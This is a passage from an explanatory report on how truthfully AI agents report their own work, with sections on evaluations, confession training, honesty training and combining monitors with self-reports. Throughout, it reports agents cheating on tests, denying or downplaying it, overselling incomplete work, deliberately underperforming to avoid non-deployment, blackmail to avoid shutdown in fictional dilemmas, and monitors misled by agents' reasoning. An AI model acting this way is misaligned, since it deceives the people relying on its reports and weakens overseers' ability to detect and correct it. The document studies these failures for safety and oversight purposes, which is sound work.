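| "I reviewed all 40" | "Yes" | False claim, then denial |

Only the first row counts towards the disclosure rate. If most of the failures end in an admission, the firm can recover a lot of information by adding the question to every job, but if most end in a denial, it has to look at the trajectory instead.

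Whether a test counts omissions as well as false claims can also change how models compare. In OverclaimBench, about 75 percent of each model's incomplete reviews ended in a misleading report for both Grok 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 74 percent of its incomplete reviews and left the gap unmentioned in 2 percent. Grok 4.6 left the gap unmentioned in 66 percent and made an explicit false claim in only 10 percent. A tester who counted only false claims would have judged Grok far more honest, although its incomplete reviews led to misleading reports about as often.

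### What models admit about cheating

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted how often models cheated on cybersecurity tests and then asked them about it. In these tests, a model must find a hidden string of characters inside a simulated computer system. The model has to hack to succeed, but each task limits what it may attack and how. AISI counted a model as cheating if it broke a rule or went outside the task's scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

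AISI tested five models with 475 runs each, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*. An automated monitor read the reasoning and actions in every run. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much cheating it missed by using examples that people had identified by hand. People also review the transcripts behind the capability results that AISI publishes.

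Every model cheated in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI treats these as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. With 475 runs, a rate near 10 percent has a margin of error of almost 3 points either way, so the true order of neighbouring models could easily be different.

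AISI saw no clear trend between a model's capability and how much it cheats, and concluded that how developers train a model substantially affects its cheating. Five recent models from two companies is a small sample for judging a trend.

When AISI asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, they didn't consistently acknowledge the cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Models that acknowledged the action often said it was allowed. AISI cautions that genuine misunderstanding may explain some of this, and its use of the word "cheating" isn't meant to imply an intention to deceive.

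If a model describes what it did but insists that the rules allowed it, the firm still has the facts and can apply the rules itself. It can't do that from the report of a model that denies the action. AISI's "less than half" figure is therefore not a rate of lying, since some models may have misunderstood the rules. To check for this, testers could ask a copy of the model that hasn't attempted the task whether the rules permit the action. If the copy says no, misunderstanding is a less likely explanation.

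The chain of thought often contained nothing that showed what the models understood. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write for each action, wrote none in 87 percent of its cheating cases. In 40 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, the reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action. The best evidence that a model knew it was cheating comes from cases in which it considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

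Agents also make false denials in ordinary work. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safeguard and then denied it when a user asked directly, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*.

### Overselling work that is hard to check

Much of the work that the firm would most like to delegate has neither the definite answers nor the explicit rules of AISI's tasks. Ryan Greenblatt described his experience with such work in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). His account is one expert's observation, based mostly on working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and he gives no counts.

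Greenblatt found that on large and loosely specified tasks, the models often stopped early and claimed to have finished. They tended to skip the trickier parts, especially where a reader wouldn't immediately notice the omission. Their reports listed at length what they had done. A section on limitations might mention the missing part without making clear that the agent had simply skipped it. Greenblatt hadn't seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie, but he writes that he would consider a human colleague who behaved this way pathologically dishonest.

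When Greenblatt asked a model that had left a job unfinished, "did you complete the full instructions?", it typically replied at once that it hadn't. He takes this as a sign that the model might have known "at some level" that it hadn't finished. The mathematics experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that the model may instead back down whenever someone questions its work. Asking the same question after jobs that the model did complete would help distinguish these explanations.

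Greenblatt points out that his use is unusual because he sets harder tasks than most people, leaves agents to run alone for longer, and often works on problems that are hard to check. He expects people who work closely with an agent on ordinary programming to see much less of this behaviour. He also thought there was about a 70 percent chance that it would be greatly reduced within a year for tasks like his. For work so hard to check that human experts often disagree about it, he thought similar problems would very likely persist.

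He also found that AI reviewers were surprisingly easy to mislead. An agent's write-up sometimes convinced a reviewer that the agent had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer exactly what kind of cheating to look for. This also affects measurements of honesty, because most of them rely on an AI judge, and a judge that sees only the report can end up measuring how convincing it is rather than how truthful it is. OverclaimBench reduces this risk by giving its judge a list of the files the agent actually opened.

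Six months later, the research group Epoch AI documented similar overselling by newer models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new method for training AI models. Epoch AI compared their methods with one from a human-written paper that neither model had seen. After adjustments for training speed and for gains that fell outside the task, Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, while Fable 5's achieved no real improvement.

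Both write-ups made the work look better than it was. When the models struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but in its write-up it mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures. Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up. Both models also described their inventions in detail, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing methods they had drawn on.

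Owen and Bye note that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so a benchmark that counts only false statements might have passed both. The case covers only two models and one research problem, and they aren't sure how far it reflects intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The case is still stronger evidence than Greenblatt's impressions, because the transcripts record what the models understood at the time.

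### Cheating rates and what changes them

Testers have compared more current models on cheating than on admitting it. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, gives agents difficult tasks in ten categories, including mathematics, client work and board games. Each task makes clear that the user expects honest work, for example through a job interview setting. Most categories also include a clue that leads to the answer, such as a log file that names another candidate's submission. Finding the clue doesn't count as cheating, but following it to the answer does.

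The overall cheating rates range from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok 4.7, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 46 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 47 percent. An agent that opened the forbidden file and then admitted it still counts as having cheated, so these rates don't measure how truthful the agents' reports are. A model that cheats often could report its actions more truthfully than one that rarely cheats.

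Small changes to the test greatly changed some models' results. When Phan and colleagues added a sentence telling the agent to solve the problem itself and submit its own work, GPT-6 Astra's rate fell from 47 to 4 percent, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 75 to 80 percent. Muse Spark 1.3's rate rose from 42 to 97 percent when they replaced its developer's harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) with a general one.

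On a different benchmark, tests by the security startup Gray Swan put Opus 5.5 at 4.1 percent and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8 percent, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Part of the drop for Astra may be real progress between versions, but the temptations also differ between the two benchmarks. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent passed up the opportunities they had planned.

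They also found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less often than three newer ones on matched tasks. The older models found fewer of the clues and acted on fewer of those they found. AISI saw no clear trend, but it tested only fairly recent models, so the two results don't contradict each other.

### From a measured rate to a new job

Suppose the firm has tested its agent on 100 known defects, and the agent disclosed 60 of them. Sampling error alone makes the true disclosure rate on similar jobs uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. The developer then releases a new version of the model.

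A truthfulness figure measured on one version of an agent may not hold for the next, even if the new version does the work equally well. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained the same small model on arithmetic puzzles 20 times, changing only the random seed. The resulting models solved between 34 and 49 percent of the puzzles and admitted between 26 and 90 percent of their failures. In another experiment, the researchers changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which alters tiny rounding errors, and the share of failures admitted still ranged from 19 to 85 percent.

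The training rewarded correct answers and ignored admissions, so admissions could drift. Large commercial models get much more varied training, some of it meant to encourage honesty, so they may be steadier. But the instability persisted in a model with about five times as many parameters, although problem-solving ability also varied more in that model. The firm would be wise to repeat its test after each update.

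It also has to know how often each kind of job goes wrong. Let p be the share of jobs with a defect and d the disclosure rate, and assume that the agent never reports a defect that isn't there. If a report mentions no defect, the chance that the job has one anyway is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

For the firm's ordinary jobs, p is 1 percent. For an ambitious research project it might be 50 percent (again an invented figure).

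| Disclosure rate | Chance of a hidden defect, ordinary job | Chance of a hidden defect, research project |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 0.7% | 43% |
| 60% | 0.4% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 9% |

For the same agent with a 60 percent disclosure rate, the chance of a defect after a clean report is 1 in 250 in one case and more than 1 in 4 in the other. The calculation assumes that the agent is equally candid about both kinds of job, but Greenblatt's account suggests that it would be less candid about the research.

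A report's content gives some further information about the job. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, the testers compared final reports with the records of the work. The records contradicted nine reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 cases, the true rate of false admissions could still be as high as about 13 percent. But the pattern makes sense if agents' errors mostly make their work look better, and it suggests that the firm should generally believe an agent that admits to a failure and that it learns less from one that claims success.

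An agent might also report more candidly when it suspects a test, which would make the firm's measurements too favourable. In CheatBench, agents that voiced such a suspicion cheated in 75 percent of runs, compared with 62 percent for the others. This is some reassurance that agents don't cheat less when they suspect a test, but it doesn't show whether they report more candidly. An agent could also suspect a test without writing it down.

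Truthfulness is hardest to measure in reports on work that nobody can check. The firm can estimate it by setting problems to which only the firm knows the answers, as Epoch AI did with its unseen paper. It can also choose jobs whose results become clear with time, such as sales forecasts, and compare the reports with events a year later, though by then the developer will probably have replaced the model.

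## Training agents to report truthfully

The delegating firm can measure how candid its agents are, but it usually can't retrain them. The agents' developer can retrain them by changing what earns reward. Sam Marks, whose group at Anthropic ran Wang and colleagues' honesty experiments, distinguishes two hopes for this kind of training.

One approach is to correct a model's dishonest disposition. The developer finds cases in which the model lies and trains it to tell the truth there, hoping it will become more truthful in other cases too. The other approach is to create a separate output in which the model has never been rewarded for lying. The ordinary report might still make the work look better than it is, because such reports scored well in training, but the firm could read the separate output instead.

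Marks takes the second hope seriously because something like it already exists. Models sometimes write in their chain of thought that they are about to cheat, then present the result as sound work. He thinks this happens because hiding the plan in their reasoning brings no extra reward. An honest output created deliberately would need access to everything the model knows without inheriting its tendency to conceal, and it isn't obvious that training can separate the knowledge from the tendency.

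### How a confession works

OpenAI's version of the separate output is the confession, a self-report that the model writes after its main answer and that training rewards only for honesty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the procedure, which the company tried on a version of GPT-5 Thinking:

1. The model does the task and gives its main answer.
2. A system message asks it to report on that answer.
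3. The model lists the instructions and objectives, explicit or implicit, that the answer should have satisfied. It assesses whether the answer satisfied each one, and then lists any ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.
4. A judge, which is another AI model, scores the report for completeness and accuracy.
5. The score affects only how the model learns to write confessions. The main answer has its own reward, which nothing in the confession can raise or lower.

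Suppose an agent opens 31 of 40 contracts, claims to have reviewed them all, and gets a good score because the grader doesn't notice. If the agent then confesses to skipping nine, it keeps the first reward and earns a second one. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line that pays wrongdoers for turning themselves in and lets them keep what they gained.

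In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. That figure is a share of all cases, so the share of violations the model confessed to depends on how often it broke an instruction. If it did so in 40 percent of cases, it confessed to 89 percent of its violations, but if it did so in only 10 percent, it confessed to 56 percent.

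Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had done nothing wrong, but when it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to write that this had caused it to fail an objective and less likely to write that it was unsure whether anything had happened.

Results on one test seemed to get worse. The model had learned that its developer wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50 percent, so it gave some wrong answers on purpose. Most of the confessions counted as failures admitted to the wrong answers but left out the reason. A firm that read such a confession would know the work was bad, but not that the agent had sabotaged it.

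### The incentive to confess

Barak and colleagues accept that a model that can trick the grader of its main answer can presumably trick the judge of its confession too. But they argue that a true confession is usually the easier way to earn the reward.

They imagine a programming problem so hard that an honest attempt has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50 percent chance. The trick is the better bet. Now suppose that denying the trick would also fool the confession judge half the time. If the judge accepts a true confession 90 percent of the time, confessing earns more. In general, honesty wins if

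a > d

where a is the chance that the judge accepts a true confession and d is the chance that a lie gets past it.

They give two reasons to expect a to be high. An agent that cheated can show exactly how it did so, and a judge can check one specific admission more easily than it can search a whole answer for problems. Misconduct should be easier to prove the more blatant and deliberate it is, so confessions should work best for deliberate cheating and worst for honest confusion. OpenAI found this pattern. In almost all the cases confessions missed, the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake.

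OpenAI also tested the argument with a judge it knew to be weak, one that was bad at counting. The model had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, such as a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to print "(12)" after a sentence regardless of its real length, and the judge often accepted the label.

The same weak judge scored the confessions. Gabriel Wu, one of the OpenAI researchers, said the judge initially recognised wrong word counts in the main answers about 50 percent of the time. That rate fell during training, while the share of these failures that the model confessed to rose to nearly 100 percent. In its confession about the chef's letter, the model wrote that it had labelled the sentences with word counts but had not met the requirement.

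Because the judge was the same, its quality can't explain why the answers and the confessions moved in opposite directions. But OpenAI did not repeat the experiment without rewarding confessions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from that reward. Wu expected confessions to be much less accurate without it, but Marks doubted this. In unpublished experiments, he had seen no sign that models that learn to cheat become more likely to hide it when asked, and he thought their confessions might even improve. A wrong word count is also easy to verify once someone has pointed it out, unlike most defects in research.

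### Learning to admit small errors

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, pursued the first hope with very little training. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. After each answer, the user asks whether it was true, and the model replies honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on the resulting 770 examples, including the false answers, so that it learned both to make mistakes and to admit them.

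They then gave the model much longer tasks, of 20 to 150 turns, in which a system prompt told it to pursue a hidden objective and keep it secret. In one task, it booked travel for conference visitors but had to use American Airlines even when other flights were far cheaper. In another, it organised a day trip while sending the user's location to an outside email address.

Without the training, the model always denied having a hidden objective when asked directly. With it, the model admitted to nearly every one and made false admissions in at most 1 percent of the runs that had no hidden objective. The F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives detected with the share of detections that are correct, rose from 0 to 0.98. Under further questioning, the trained model revealed between 28 and 100 percent of the details, depending on the task, while the untrained model revealed none.

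The most useful finding for a developer is that the model has to make the mistakes itself. When Li and colleagues inserted the false answers and trained only the admissions, later questioning recovered no details of the objectives. Before training, the model was already 99 percent accurate about whether an answer was true, so there was little dishonesty to correct. Training it to give false answers, without the admissions, reduced that accuracy to 72 percent. Marks concludes more generally that a model won't become more honest from training on examples where it would have told the truth anyway, such as saying that elephants are larger than mice.

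Admissions also have to match what the model believes. Li and colleagues chose questions so hard that the model consistently and confidently gave the same wrong answer. Training it to reject those answers mostly eliminated the benefit, while training it to endorse them, in line with its beliefs, preserved much of it. Developers who grade reports strictly against the facts on problems too hard for the model may therefore be teaching it something other than honesty.

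These results are less relevant to finished work than the F1 score suggests. The researchers scored the model on whether it revealed what the system prompt had told it to do. In some tasks it often failed to achieve the hidden objective, and the test didn't measure whether it reported those failures correctly. Confessing also meant disobeying the system prompt. The training reduced how often the model followed system instructions over conflicting user instructions from 72 to 61 percent, so part of the apparent honesty may come from weaker obedience to system prompts. Li and colleagues think this contributed but probably wasn't the main cause.

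How the researchers asked also mattered. The model revealed most when they began with a forced choice between two statements and then moved to open questions. When they began by asking openly what its secret objective was, it more often denied having one. Questions about causing harm worked less well than questions about honesty. The firm could consider this when writing follow-up questions for its own agents.

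### Plain honesty training and the separate channel

Wang and colleagues compared both hopes in one study. They generated about 10,000 system prompts that encouraged deception, together with honest responses. In one example, the system prompt tells an automotive assistant to play down serious faults. A user describes a grinding noise from the brakes, and the assistant says the car should be fine to drive. When the user asks whether that advice was honest, the assistant admits that it was minimising a dangerous problem.

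This training raised average honesty in five unfamiliar settings from 27 to 52 percent, and adding a prompt that called for complete honesty raised it to 65 percent. Two of the settings used Claude Sonnet 3.7 as Anthropic released it, and three used models that researchers trained to lie or conceal something. Almost any further training might erase an artificial habit of lying, so as a comparison Wang and colleagues also trained models on unrelated material such as computer code and web text. The honesty data had a clearly larger effect.

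Results varied widely around the average. With training and prompting combined, honesty reached about 80 percent or more in three settings. It was much lower for a model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. For that model, honesty training alone achieved 36 percent and prompting alone 10 percent. It isn't certain how well the model understood its own goal, so the highest achievable score may be well below 100 percent.

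For the separate channel, the researchers trained the model to be completely honest inside a special tag. The model still sometimes lied there, about the same things it lied about in its ordinary answers. The training also made its ordinary answers more honest, so behavior was carrying over in both directions. To separate the two outputs more sharply, the researchers gave the honest one a formal, third-person style full of drawings made from text characters. They also trained the ordinary output to lie in answer to the same questions. None of these versions clearly beat training the model to be honest in general.

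Marks remains optimistic about the separate channel but no longer expects it to be easy. The failed attempt shows that labelling an output as honest, and rewarding only honesty in it, may not be enough to keep out habits learned elsewhere. But the attempt used older Claude models and fairly simple training, while OpenAI's confessions use reinforcement learning on a stronger model, so confessions may still work.

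The study also found that lying models did not defend their lies very consistently. In a new conversation, the researchers gave a model transcripts of its own responses and asked it to score how likely each was to contain a falsehood. Given one honest and one dishonest response, it scored the dishonest one higher 82 percent of the time on average. Honesty training and prompting raised this to 88 percent. More complicated methods that read or altered the model's internal activity did worse than training and prompting.

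### More honest or more thorough

Marks welcomed OpenAI's confession research but questioned whether it had made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without special training. OpenAI's tests gave the model reasons to misbehave in its main answer, but no clear reason to lie about that afterwards. The researchers also found no deliberate omissions when they examined the trained model's failed confessions.

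At first Marks suspected that the model had simply learned the preferences of the judge that scored it in training. Boaz Barak and Wu replied that he had misunderstood the measurements. The tests used tasks unlike those in training and a different judging prompt, which asked whether the confession revealed one particular misbehaviour, such as answering questions wrongly on purpose. Marks accepted the correction and rewrote that part of his critique without his original explanation.

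Marks kept his broader doubt, and one of Wu's replies supported it. Wu reported that the model had made no intentional omissions before the training either. If so, the training had no deliberate concealment to remove in those tests. Marks concluded that the training had probably made confessions more comprehensive, or made the model better at writing them, neither of which need involve honesty. Wu thought this might be right. He had noticed that the judge used in training seemed to score longer confessions higher, and these contain more sentences that another judge could count as an admission. On some tests, the model also confessed slightly more often to things it had not done.

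But Wu would not rule out a real gain in honesty, and he argued that for most purposes, trying harder to find the truth is close to being more honest. Barak agreed that blatant lying in confessions was rare, thought the confessions had become more precise, and was cautiously optimistic about the separate channel. He wanted to train confessions at a much larger scale to find out.

On most jobs, the firm wouldn't care which explanation is right. If an agent rereads its work more carefully and discloses 75 defects instead of 60, the firm has 15 fewer to find. The explanation matters when an agent already knows about a defect and has learned not to report such defects, because extra thoroughness won't change that. To tell the two explanations apart, Marks proposed testing confession training in a situation where the model confesses dishonestly before the training. He also suggested asking for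 the same information in an ordinary follow-up question. If that question works equally well, the special format adds nothing.

### When silence pays

A commenter on the post by Barak and colleagues raised a more serious objection. The incentive argument assumes that the judge is more likely to accept a true confession than a lie. The commenter thought this was likely true today but would not stay true for long, because a capable model may learn to say what the judge would believe after looking at the easily visible evidence.

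Suppose an agent has tampered with a measurement so subtly that the judge has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing. If the agent explains the tampering truthfully, the judge has a 5 percent chance of misunderstanding the explanation and marking it inaccurate. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the judge accepts its confession and 0 if the judge rejects it. It therefore earns 0.999 on average if it leaves out the tampering, perhaps admitting to a few minor faults instead, and 0.95 if it tells the truth. Training would then teach the agent to leave out the tampering, whether or not it intended to deceive.

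Barak replied that OpenAI was exploring ways to strengthen the judge, for example by letting it use more computing than the model it was judging. The company was also adding a heavy penalty for leaving any tampering or judgement call out of a confession. Let q be the chance that the judge notices an omission, m the chance that it misunderstands a true disclosure, and K the penalty for an omission it notices, as a multiple of the ordinary reward. Telling the truth then earns more if

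q(1 + K) > m

With the commenter's figures, the penalty must be more than 49 times the ordinary reward. A better judge detects more and misinterprets less, so the penalty can be much smaller. If q rises to 1 percent and m falls to 2 percent, the penalty only has to be larger than the ordinary reward.

The commenter suggested another remedy, a bonus that grows with the seriousness of the worst thing the agent accurately confesses. In the original example, a bonus of 6 percent of the ordinary reward would make telling the truth the better option for the agent. If the judge understood such explanations only 20 percent of the time, the bonus would have to be about four times the ordinary reward. But a bonus that large could tempt an innocent agent to invent a serious fault, because it would expect to gain from the lie whenever the judge was more than 20 percent likely to believe it. The firm's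 reviewers would have to deal with the false alarms.

Christiano and colleagues illustrated the same problem with the diamond in the vault. Another reader of the post explained why more training might not solve it. Random errors by the judge tend to average out, but these errors all favour an agent that predicts what the judge believes. A third reader answered that the agent rarely knows exactly how the judge works, so predicting the judge's beliefs may be harder than reporting what happened. Barak argued similarly that confessing is the safer choice for an agent that can't be sure what it will get away with.

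Developers could also plant opportunities to cheat in training tasks, much as the firm plants defects in its jobs. Because they would know about these opportunities in advance, they could reward true reports of cheating that the judge alone would have missed. The commenter worried that this works only if honesty about planted opportunities carries over to real ones. A capable schemer might recognise the planted ones and be honest only about those.

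Barak hoped that enough training could turn honesty in confessions into a reflex that even a very capable model couldn't suppress. He acknowledged that a model aware of this reflex might look for ways around it, and that researchers don't yet know how to prevent this.

The two sides disagree more about future systems than about current ones. The commenter expected confessions to expose blatant cheating and to help align early human-level AI, but to do little for vastly superhuman systems or for loosely defined work on which a model holds back effort. OpenAI's tests can't settle this disagreement, because in each one the testers were looking for a kind of misbehaviour they had already defined. For the firm, the objection applies most to work that is hard to check, where a judge will notice few omissions and may misunderstand many honest explanations.

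### What confessions cost and what they miss

Training confessions takes extra computing, since the developer has to generate a second output and run a judge on it, but the developer doesn't need to know whether each main answer was right. OpenAI points out that a developer that knew for certain when a model had broken a rule could penalise the violation directly. According to Barak and colleagues, not needing to know whether answers are right also lets developers add confessions to ordinary training tasks instead of building special tests of honesty, so confession training can grow along with the rest of the training. OpenAI's published experiments have so far used relatively little computing and data.

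Confessions come too late to prevent harm, unlike flags that an agent is trained to raise as misconduct happens. They also help little with errors that the agent doesn't recognise, because candour can't reveal those. But if Marks is right that confession training makes models more thorough, an agent might find some of these errors on a second look, which could be worth as much to the firm as any gain in candour.

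Because the format is fixed, a model might also answer every question honestly and never raise a problem that nobody asked about, as Barak and colleagues note. An agent could confirm that it had searched all 40 contracts and reported every matching clause, without mentioning that several of the contracts had expired. A chain of thought is less rigid and might reveal this. OpenAI has had mixed results from giving monitors the confession along with the chain of thought.

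### Whether honesty training carries over

Developers can't train an agent on every job it will do, so they rely on honesty learned in some tasks carrying over to others. Anthropic's largest recent study of this question, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), measured harmful actions instead of false reports, but its lesson probably applies to both. The study used fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of them on average.

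Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the test, in which an assistant behaved well. Misbehaviour fell only to 15 percent. It fell to about 3 percent when the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, and to about 1 percent with more of the same data. But training on examples this similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader audit.

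Kutasov and colleagues then tried training on conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and asked for advice. These looked much less like the test, because the model only gave advice and took no actions. Training on them worked about as well on the original dilemmas with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better in the audit. The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, misbehaviour rose to 19 percent.

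A developer could make the same mistake with honesty. An agent trained on jobs with broken file tools until it reported every failure would score very well on that test but might still oversell its research. Teaching a model why a client needs to know about failures may work better than showing it many accurate reports, though the study did not test this.

The benefits also have to survive the rest of training. In Feng and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the willingness to admit failure drifted widely when training rewarded only correct answers. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvement from documents about the constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning, but the tasks in that stage were aimed at preventing harm. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating. An agent could therefore learn to write optimistic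 reports if they keep scoring well, despite good earlier training.

Honesty training may also affect models differently, so a method that made one developer's agent more candid might do less for another's. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models different documents about how they should behave, then identical alignment training, and found that the models could end up with different values.

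In Anthropic's most recent overall assessment, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. This makes trained self-reports more attractive, since OpenAI found that confessions worked even when a model had answered without any chain of thought, but it also leaves the firm with less evidence for checking those reports. The firm should therefore test a developer's honesty training on the kinds of work the firm does, using jobs that don't resemble the developer's published examples.

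## Using monitoring and self-reports on the same work

On every job, the delegating firm can use both a monitor and agents that report their own failures. How much it gains from using both depends on whether they catch different problems.

### A direct comparison

Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) compared the two methods in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*. They trained agents on about 400 pairs of trajectories to call a reporting tool whenever they misbehaved covertly. They then tested the agents in 15 new environments and counted how often an agent misbehaved successfully without being detected.

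| Agent | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% |

The trained agents raised almost no false alarms, and the training reduced undetected misconduct more than comparable external monitors did. A strong monitor missed 38 to 46 percent of the cases that the agents reported themselves. When the researchers stress-tested the two methods, neither was reliable alone, and combining them worked best.

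This is the closest thing to a direct test of the firm's question, but the models are old by now, and the researchers had instructed the agent to commit most of the misconduct. An agent that misbehaves on instruction has no goal of its own to protect by staying silent. The training also concerned covert misconduct, which the agent knows about by definition, whereas many of the firm's 100 defects are probably mistakes that the agent may not know it made.

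### Self-reports without the training

Most firms will use agents that nobody has trained this way. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave four open-weight models tools for reporting themselves to an AI or human monitor. The tasks tempted the models to follow a planted hint, use a leaked answer or tailor advice to a user's age or other personal attribute. A separate judge, GPT-5, read each full session and decided whether the model had misbehaved.

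When reporting was optional, the models made about 16 reports for every 100 cases that the judge flagged. Requiring at least one call to the reporting tools raised this to 87, and tying the model's evaluation to a call raised it to 147. When required to use the tools, one model reported itself in about 72 percent of sessions, although only 57 percent warranted it. Pressure to report therefore increases reporting, but many of the reports are false alarms that someone has to review.

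Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models never reported high-severity misbehaviour, but their more detailed results suggest that the models reported some serious cases as minor. The judge rated 478 of the reported cases as medium or high severity, and the models had labelled 474 of those as low. When the models could choose between a junior, a senior and a lead human reviewer, they mostly chose the junior one and almost never the lead. The firm can still use such reports, but it shouldn't let the agent decide how urgent they are or who reads them.

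Agents often write down in their reasoning what they leave out of their reports. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave agents 20 small programming tasks in which one of the five tests contradicted the specification, so no correct program could pass them all. Two Claude models never cheated. Five other models cheated in a total of 467 episodes. They recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 97 percent of these episodes, but clearly explained it in their reports in only 30 percent and disclosed it at least partly in 55 percent.

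The models differed so much that a single average would mislead the firm. Kimi K3 disclosed the conflict at least partly in all 83 of its cheating episodes, while Gemini 3.6 Flash did so in 17 of 120. A monitor that reads the models' reasoning would add little to Kimi's reports but would reveal nearly everything that Gemini's reports left out.

Whoever reads a report also has to recognise the disclosures in it. Ozer and Nti had planned to find disclosures by searching for keywords, which turned up 95. Two AI judges reading the same reports agreed on 259. Many of the disclosures the search missed used neutral phrases such as "calibration expectation" for a special case that broke the specification. If the firm filters its reports for words like "failed" or "skipped", it will miss many of the disclosures in them.

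### Confessions as evidence for a monitor

A monitor can read an agent's self-report along with the rest of the evidence. Barak and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's confessions by showing a monitor the confession either instead of the chain of thought or in addition to it. In many tests, the monitor did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, though in some cases confessions improved its score.

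This may be partly because the tests were a poor match for confessions. A confession lists the instructions that an answer failed to meet, but many of the tests asked whether a hint or a bias had influenced the answer, which isn't necessarily a violation. Barak and colleagues call their comparison an initial stab and think reward hacking would be a fairer subject.

They also argue that confessions should contain information that no outside monitor can see, because the model writes its confession with access to everything it computed during the task, including reasoning it never put into words. They had not yet tested how much this helps.

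The same closeness may make a model too lenient. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate an action either in a fresh conversation or in the conversation where they had just taken it. In a coding test, a working patch outscored a broken one 99 percent of the time when the model rated them in a fresh conversation, 92 percent when it rated its patch in its next turn, and 89 percent when it did so in the same turn. The models erred mainly by rating their own broken patches too highly. In another test, this leniency made a monitor five times as likely to approve insecure code.

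Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect on the bias. The bias came from where the code appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually written the code. A firm that tests its monitor on a fixed set of examples could therefore overestimate how well an agent checks its own work.

Khullar and colleagues tested models that had not been trained to confess, and such training might counteract the leniency. For now, the firm can ask both the agent that did the job and a fresh copy that reads the trajectory. The agent may know things it never wrote down, while the copy has less information but is probably a stricter judge.

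An agent's words can also mislead a monitor. In September 2026, Anthropic ran one of its offline monitors over records of the summer's cybersecurity incidents, in which the models had been told that they were working in a simulation. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of one agent's actions when it could read the agent's reasoning, in which the agent kept repeating that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 percent. But in another incident, the monitor would probably have missed the harm if the agent hadn't noticed it and written about it in its reasoning.

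A firm that always removes the reasoning would miss the second case, and one that always includes it would miss the first. The firm could catch both by running the monitor once with the reasoning and once without, then reviewing anything either run flags. That doubles the computing and adds some false alarms.

### How many defects escape both

The firm's monitor catches 80 of the 100 serious defects, and its agents disclose 60. The defects that stay hidden are those that the monitor misses and the agents don't disclose.

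If the agents are as likely to disclose a defect the monitor missed as one it caught, they will disclose 60 percent of the 20 missed defects, and 8 will stay hidden. But the number hidden could be anywhere from 0, if the agents disclose all 20, to 20, if they disclose none.

| | Misses never coincide | Misses are independent | Misses coincide fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by both | 40 | 48 | 60 |
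| Found only by the monitor | 40 | 32 | 20 |
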